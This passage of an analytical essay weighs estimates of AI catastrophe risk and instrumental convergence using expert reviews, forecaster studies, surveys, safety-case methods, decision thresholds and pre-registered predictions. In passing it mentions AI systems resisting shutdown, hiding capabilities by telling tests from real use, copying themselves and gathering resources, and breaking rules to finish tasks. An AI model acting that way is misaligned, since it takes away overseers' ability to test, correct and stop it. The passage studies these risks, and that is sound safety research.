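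The critics seem right about claims precise enough to bet on, while Ngo seems right about broad theories. Almost everyone thinks Newton's mechanics is not exactly true, so their credence in it should be close to 0. Yet they can be nearly certain that it will predict the next solar eclipse to within a minute. For a theory like this, credences in particular predictions are more useful than a credence in the whole theory. In the worked assessment, the credences of 0.95, 0.44 and 0.04 mean that the theory is probably right about what would help agents and probably wrong about how far most of them would go to get it.

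## Comparing the result with other people's estimates

The worked assessment put the probability of Goal Pursuit at 0.44 and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit at 0.04. Other people's estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of millions, even though they have studied much the same arguments. Anyone who makes their own estimate has to decide how far to move it towards someone else's.

### When someone else's estimate is evidence

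Another person's high estimate supports a claim only if they would have been less likely to give it if the claim were false. This is often true of people who know something relevant that you don't, such as an engineer who has trained large models and seen which habits they pick up. It is also true of people with a good record on similar questions, even if they can't explain their reasoning. If it rains after about 70% of a forecaster's "70% chance of rain" forecasts, you can rely on those forecasts without understanding the atmosphere.

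Agreement is much stronger evidence if people reached it independently. Suppose two people start with a credence of 5%, and each finds evidence that raises it to 20%. If their evidence was independent, someone who learns of both pieces should have a credence of about 54%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 4.75. If they both read the same article, the figure should stay at 20%. Most people who accept instrumental convergence got the argument from Omohundro, Bostrom or someone who had read them. Someone who has already read the argument therefore learns little from the number of people it persuaded, except that they looked for a mistake and didn't find one.

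### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked a range of people to review his report, which put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%. Twelve agreed to make their reviews public. Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares the highest, over 77%. The median was about 3%, but Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and they were responding to a report that contained Carlsmith's numbers, so this isn't equivalent to a poll of independent experts.

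Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The table compares their medians with the answers of Thorstad and of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was among the most worried reviewers:

| Premise, if the earlier ones are true | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
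| It becomes feasible to build the systems by 2070 | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power | 0.1% | 58% | 75% |
| Some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.5% | 5% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 0.00002% | 1% | 65% |

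Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about the first premise and the last. Kokotajlo's figure is 750 times Thorstad's for the third premise and 190 times for the fifth, which accounts for most of the gap between their overall estimates. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. Soares, by contrast, expected people to respond so badly that they would fail even if alignment weren't very hard. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure much too low.

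The reviewers also disagreed about timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel and David Wallace gave only a 10% to 30% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, which partly explains their low totals. But they wrote before ChatGPT existed, and by 2024 Aschenbrenner was arguing that AI systems could match human researchers by 2027. The reasoning behind an old estimate can still be useful when its total is out of date.

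The superforecasters thought the third premise, which depends heavily on instrumental convergence, was more likely than Carlsmith did (58% against 40%). Their total was lower, at 1%, because they doubted that the resulting failures would be so large or so permanent, not because they were more skeptical of instrumental convergence.

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith explains why he moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower ones. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how well their record applied to such distant questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people giving lower estimates than his. The last reason is good, because news that someone fully expected shouldn't change their credence. But Carlsmith accepts that if high estimates from the superforecasters would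 have raised his own, their low ones must reduce it at least a little.

### Eight weeks of argument

Such gaps may exist because the two sides have never properly listened to each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

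Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of policy responses to AI, not the debate.

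Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Each group could summarize the other's case well, and members of both groups listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern. One sceptic called it possible and "perhaps likely, under certain preconditions".

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly arithmetic, since a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more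 than a 10% chance that it will rise above 1%.

Much of the gap came from longer-term expectations. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median probabilities were much closer for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

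The concerned participants also gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, whereas people who expect continuity can point to the record. Another reader agreed but said that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. That reader took the failure to persuade people with such good forecasting records as a very strong sign that the argument wasn't good enough.

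That conclusion is too strong. The organisers chose sceptics who had already put the risk of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament, so they had already found the argument unpersuasive. Large changes of mind also seem uncommon in such projects. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of participants in other adversarial collaborations clearly reported that beliefs had changed. The sceptics also said that demonstrations would shift their views, so their 2023 estimates may differ from what they would say after the shutdown and shortcut experiments of 2025 and 2026.

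### What AI researchers know about the argument

Many machine-learning experts have barely encountered instrumental convergence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he invited. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.)

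Even so, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Many of these experts evidently accept something like the thesis without knowing its name. The 51% is the share of experts who agreed, though, not the probability they would give the claim.

Field found that people who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, if worried people read more about safety. Field gave each respondent a randomly chosen passage, and none of the passages clearly changed people's views. This is some evidence against his explanation, though a short passage may be too little to make anyone familiar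 with a subject.

People who have never considered an argument can't have found a flaw in it, so their low estimates of risk are little evidence that its reasoning fails. But they may know a lot about what training does to a network, which is where the argument is weakest. Asking them how likely training is to produce lasting goals would therefore be more useful than asking for a probability of catastrophe.

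AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in autumn 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Between 38% and 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

Most of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey didn't answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined because many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who fear existential risk. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

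### Who counts as an expert

No profession covers the whole argument, and each one attracts or keeps people with particular opinions:

| Group | What they are best placed to judge | Why their opinions may be unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | What training does to a network | People who think the work is too dangerous may leave, and those who stay have careers that depend on it |
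| Safety researchers | How well the argument fits tests on AI systems | Many joined the field because the argument had already persuaded them |
| Decision theorists | Whether the conclusions follow, and from which assumptions | Few have studied it, and those who publish usually have a criticism or a new proof |
| Forecasters | How often predicted disasters happen, and how institutions react | They earned their reputations on questions with quick answers |

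It therefore makes more sense to defer to others on separate parts of the argument than on the final probability. Someone could rely on decision theorists to assess Goal Realization and on machine-learning researchers to assess whether trained systems plan towards lasting goals, without adopting either group's estimate of the risk.

Forecasters have the best-documented record, but mostly on other kinds of question. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large set of results from superforecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. A study of 25-year forecasts found that experts could beat simple extrapolation on some questions, but were much less accurate than they were on forecasts of two years or less. Nobody has measured accuracy on questions that take most of a century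 to resolve.

In 2022, participants in the earlier tournament also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected 2035 and the experts 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One question isn't enough to show which group forecasts better, but the result is a reason to trust the sceptics' date of 2450 a little less. It has much less bearing on their forecasts of whether people would notice a dangerous system and stop it, which are closer to the questions on which superforecasters built their reputations.

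### When equally good judges disagree

Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't disagree about a probability if they started with the same credences and each one's current credence is common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting credences is doubtful in practice. It is especially doubtful for Goal Pursuit, where defensible starting credences range from 0.2 to 0.7.

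Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. David Christensen (2007) gives the example of two friends who have been equally reliable in the past. They split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. It seems clear that both should become much less confident in their answers. On the conciliatory view, you should move towards a peer's opinion, and on the strictest version you should give it as much weight as your own.

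Thomas Kelly (2005) defended the opposite, steadfast view. If one person has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first has no reason to change their mind, because the evidence still supports the same conclusion. Splitting the difference would give a mistake the same weight as a correct judgement. But the person who is wrong will usually feel just as entitled to stand firm.

Suppose two peers estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and 50%. They could respond in several ways:

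| Response | Person who began at 5% | Person who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 5% | 50% |
| Move a quarter of the way in log-odds | 10% | 32% |
| Average the log-odds | 19% | 19% |
| Average the probabilities | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The odds here are 1/19 and 1, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of √(1/19), or about 0.23, which is a probability of 19%.

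Averaging the probabilities is right for someone who thinks that one of the two estimates is correct but has no idea which. Averaging the log-odds is more natural if both people have made rough readings of the same evidence, since evidence multiplies odds. The choice matters a lot when an estimate is extreme. For Thorstad's 0.00002% and Kokotajlo's 65%, averaging the probabilities gives 32.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.06%. If Thorstad had said 0.1% instead, averaging the log-odds would give about 4%. So before averaging log-odds, one should ask whether the smallest estimate allows enough for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Bates's figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean, and a critic raised the related objection that this is the wrong way to combine probabilities across possible worlds.

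Following the steadfast view seems too stubborn in the case of the restaurant bill, where the friends can compare only their answers. People who disagree about AI can also compare their premises. If the person at 50% has a higher estimate only because they expect training to produce agents that put little weight on people, the two can discuss only that premise. If they still disagree, each has reason to move part of the way toward the other's estimate, and further if the other knows more about that premise.

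None of the people above estimated Catastrophic Goal Pursuit itself, so averaging 0.04 with their probabilities of catastrophe would be a mistake. Their answers are more useful for checking the inputs to the 0.04 estimate. The reviewers' estimates for the third premise ran from 0.001 to 0.8, which suggests the assessment's range of 0.05 to 0.5 for agents that put little weight on people may be too narrow, especially at the low end.

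## Reporting, acting on and revising the credence

Readers can't tell from a probability of 0.44 for Goal Pursuit whether it came from a thousand experiments or a few people's guesses. Climate scientists face the same problem when they report to governments, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their research, has rules for dealing with it.

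### Rating evidence and agreement

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask scientists to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also ask them to rate agreement as low, medium or high. Where they can, the scientists combine these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings.

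The IPCC keeps these levels of confidence separate from probabilities. Its probability scale defines "likely" as at least 66% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. The well-tested coin and the bent coin from earlier both got a credence of 0.5, but only the well-tested one had robust evidence for it.

The three versions of instrumental convergence might get these ratings:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Credence |
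|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Medium: long experience of people and organizations, but less of AI agents | High, apart from disputes about what "promote" means | High | 0.95 |
| Goal Pursuit | Limited: mixed results, mostly from short tasks | Low | None assigned | 0.44 |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Limited: mainly theoretical arguments, since nobody can yet test agents this capable | Low | None assigned | 0.04 |

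Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit get the same ratings, although one credence is eleven times the other. The ratings describe how good the evidence is, while the credences also reflect how much would have to be true for each claim to hold. The narrower claim that agents will sometimes break rules to finish a task would get higher ratings, perhaps medium evidence and medium agreement.

On the IPCC's probability scale, 0.44 counts as "about as likely as not". But Mastrandrea and colleagues say that scientists shouldn't use this phrase to express a lack of knowledge, and 0.44 partly reflects a lack of knowledge, since its inputs allowed anything from 0.15 to 0.80. When the processes behind a finding are poorly known, they ask scientists to explain what the finding depends on. Goal Pursuit depends mainly on whether training produces agents that plan towards lasting goals.

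They also suggest rating a cause and its effect separately when the cause is doubtful but the effect would be serious and nearly certain to follow. For example, we can be highly confident that an agent caring only about the decimals of pi would take control from people if doing so were safe and gave it more decimals. We can be much less confident that anyone will build such an agent. Someone who saw only the figure of 0.04 would miss this difference.

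### How official reports and safety cases state confidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the risk of loss of control in ordinary sentences. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Its summary states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also says that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

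This wording sensibly separates present systems from future ones. But "vary widely" describes only how much experts agree, so a reader can't tell whether they are interpreting good evidence differently or have hardly any. The statement about current systems also sounds firmer than another of the report's findings justifies. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities from testers. The statement also needs a date, because it covers only systems that existed by February 2026.

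A decision about a particular system needs something more detailed, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish confidence in the argument from any probability stated in its conclusion. They compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% success rate indicates how far to trust the forecaster and is not part of the forecast.

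They use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers build the argument, look for objections (called defeaters), and then decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. It has three kinds of defeater, which also apply to Goal Pursuit:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An example would be capable agents that ignored freely available resources in many long projects.
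- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance by showing that a test left the model little else to do.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Extra computing power may help with 95 of 100 tasks, but this doesn't show that agents will try to get it.

Putting numbers on such an argument can be discouraging. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in this claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They got nearly the same figure whether they multiplied the probabilities (0.993^7 is about 0.95) or added the doubts (7 × 0.7% is about 5%).

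They say that both methods assume the components are independent, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound on the probability that all the components are true even if they aren't independent. This is because the chance that at least one component is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. If an argument has five premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, the doubts add up to 50%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 50%. Multiplying gives 59%, which is correct only if the premises are independent.

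Many people who work with safety cases distrust such totals. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise using the totals mainly for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to work on first. The 0.04 for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also more useful for comparing its inputs than as a total.

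### The credence needed to act

People install smoke alarms without believing that their house will catch fire. Believing a claim normally takes a credence well above 0.5, but the credence needed to act on it depends on how burdensome the action is and what it could prevent.

Suppose that society will lose 50 units on average if a claim is true, and that a precaution costing 1 unit would remove 20% of the loss. If p is the credence in the claim, C the cost, r the share of the loss removed and L the loss, the precaution is worth taking when

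$$p\,r\,L > C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{rL}=\frac{1}{0.2\times 50}=0.1$$

So a credence above 10% is enough. Small changes to the example can move this threshold a long way (all the numbers are illustrative):

| Change to the example | Benefit if the claim is true | Total cost | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| The precaution removes only 5% of the loss | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
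| The loss is 500 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The precaution also does harm that averages 2 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

With a credence of 0.04 in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the original precaution wouldn't be worth taking unless the average loss was above 125. That average has to include cases in which the agents want to take control but never get the chance.

The last row of the table shows why caution shouldn't be treated as harmless. The heart drugs in CAST were given as a precaution against sudden death, but they killed patients. A rule that stopped only the most careful AI developers could leave the lead to less careful ones, and a long delay could lead to more deaths if AI would have sped up medical research. These are good reasons to count a precaution's risks against it, but not to ignore the risks of doing nothing. If the harm from the precaution averaged more than 9, the precaution wouldn't be worth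 taking even if the claim were certain.

### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

The same formula can seem to justify almost anything. If the loss is 1,000 trillion units, a credence of one in 100 trillion is enough to justify the precaution. Anyone could then demand money by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

One response is to ignore all probabilities below some cutoff. This stops the mugger, but it can hide a serious risk that someone has divided into small pieces. If 1,000 independent hazards each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%. Someone who applied a cutoff of one in 1,000 to each hazard separately would ignore them all.

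A better response is that we rarely know even the direction of such tiny effects. Someone who gives a one in 100 trillion chance that a payment will prevent a disaster usually has no reason to think the payment is less likely to cause one. Actions against ordinary risks can also backfire, but we often have enough evidence to tell which effect is more likely.

The objection has much less force against a credence of 0.04, which is slightly higher than the chance of throwing a double six. It has more force against people who say that AI risk would deserve priority even at one in a trillion because so many future lives are at stake. For probabilities between these, the case for acting may not depend on so enormous a loss. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% for an existential catastrophe is one of the lowest published. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive now, the expected toll would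 still be 1,600 deaths, without counting future generations. This is enough to justify a cheap and effective precaution, but not to make AI risk dominate every other problem.

### The standard of proof for policy

Thorstad argues that policymakers' unprecedented concern about existential risk from AI needs "a correspondingly strong argument". His examples include a 2023 international summit, a gift of over $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and a 2024 California bill. He also notes that if the arguments for AI risk were weaker, poverty, global health and climate change would be relatively more attractive causes.

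He is right that money has other uses, and the cost of a precaution should include the good that money would otherwise have done. But the argument for each policy should be strong enough to justify that policy, not all the interest in the subject. A summit costs far less than a ban, so a weaker argument can justify it. An argument can show that the probability of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit isn't negligible without showing that it is likely.

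A writer for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, though deeply worried about AI, has some sympathy for a demanding standard of evidence. Science has strict rules of evidence, like a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative. These rules slow science down, but they let people with very different starting opinions agree on what the evidence has established. The writer fears that weakening them for policy would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation.

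AI may change faster than researchers can establish anything about it. In a randomized trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When METR began to study tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their usual work without AI. So waiting for settled science also has risks. Still, the writer thinks researchers could reach a consensus in time, partly because there is now so much to test.

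The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule.

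Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce more evidence, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because one side is mostly discussing policies that impose large burdens and the other is discussing policies that impose small ones. Less burdensome policies can be justified at a lower credence, and the ones under discussion would also help people improve their credences. In 2025, members of the 2024 group themselves recommended that governments make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test AI models. Such rules still have drawbacks, since developers can treat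 reports as a formality and small companies may find compliance harder to afford.

Casper and colleagues also warn that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. This shows that such demands can be dishonest, but nobody has evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit comparable to the early evidence against tobacco. By 1965, when a doctor told the US Congress that it should wait for reasonably positive evidence about tobacco, the Royal College of Physicians had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

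### Research before belief

A claim can deserve research long before the evidence justifies believing it. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Casper and colleagues quote historians who note that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it; the predictions led people to look for it.

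We can calculate the value of research in the same way as the value of a precaution. Suppose the precaution still costs 1 and removes 20% of the loss, but the loss is now 100. The precaution is then worth taking only if the credence is above 5%, so a credence of 0.04 in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is slightly too low. Now suppose a study has a 30% chance of raising the credence to 0.11 and a 70% chance of lowering it to 0.01. (These average to the current credence of 0.04, as they must.) If the credence rises, the precaution has a net benefit of 0.11 × 20 − 1 = 1.2. The study is therefore worth up to 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, more than a third of the cost of the precaution.

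A study that couldn't change anyone's decision would be worth nothing by this calculation. For example, if the study could raise the credence to at most 0.045, nobody would take the precaution whatever it found.

### Writing predictions down in advance

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking precursors of loss of control, such as shutdown resistance and autonomous replication, to make assessments of that risk more concrete. People should record what they expect to find before they see the results. A useful entry includes a specific observation, a deadline, and the probability of the observation if the claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new credence in the claim if the observation occurs by the deadline and if it doesn't.

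Here are three illustrative entries for Goal Pursuit, starting from a credence of 0.44:

| Observation | Chance if Goal Pursuit is true | Chance if it is false | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, in week-long simulated projects, leading models from at least three developers gather access or computing power that their task doesn't need in over 5% of runs | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
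| By the end of 2027, models from at least two developers, clearly told to allow shutdown, resist permanent deletion at least 5 percentage points more often than a temporary pause | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| By the end of 2028, agents trained on month-long projects go on pursuing an old project's goal in over 5% of runs after a user assigns them unrelated work | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

In the first row, making the observation would multiply the starting odds by 0.50/0.15, and running the test without making the observation would multiply them by 0.50/0.85. If nobody runs the test, the credence should stay about the same.

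Many precursors don't belong in this table. If a model copied itself to another server because a researcher asked it to, that would show that it can copy itself, not that it tends to, so the event should hardly change the credence in Goal Pursuit.

Researchers also can't simply add the entries together. Suppose they make the first observation and then repeat the test on closely related models. They would probably expect the same result whether or not Goal Pursuit is true, with a probability of, say, 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. A second positive result would then raise the credence only from 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.90 if the second test were independent and as informative as the first. New evidence helps most when the claim makes it likely and the earlier evidence alone does not.

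### Signs of bad revision

The clearest sign that someone is revising a credence badly is that they count every result as support, for example by treating resistance to shutdown as confirmation and compliance as concealment. The table makes this easy to catch, because anyone whose entry shows a higher credence after either result has made a mistake. Sceptics make the same mistake if they dismiss resistance as role-play and treat compliance as proof of safety.

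Another mistake is changing the test after seeing the result. Someone who predicted resistance might say that the models weren't capable enough after all, and someone who predicted compliance might say that the scenario was too contrived. Either may be right, but they should have to record a new prediction with a new deadline, and the old one should still count.

If a credence keeps drifting in one direction, the first revision may have been too small. But a series of small falls can be reasonable when each year without a serious incident is slightly reassuring and a single such incident would have caused a large rise.

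A credence that hasn't moved is also suspicious if some of the recorded observations have happened. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people can become too attached to earlier estimates, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each person write down an estimate before the group discussion.

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving an argument to critics whose job is to find its flaws. They hope the two sides' biases will largely cancel out, as opposing lawyers' biases do in court. This works less well if one side has far more money or access to the evidence, as an AI developer usually does. For a list of predictions, a safeguard that takes less work is to have someone who expects the opposite results agree to the wording before anyone runs the tests.
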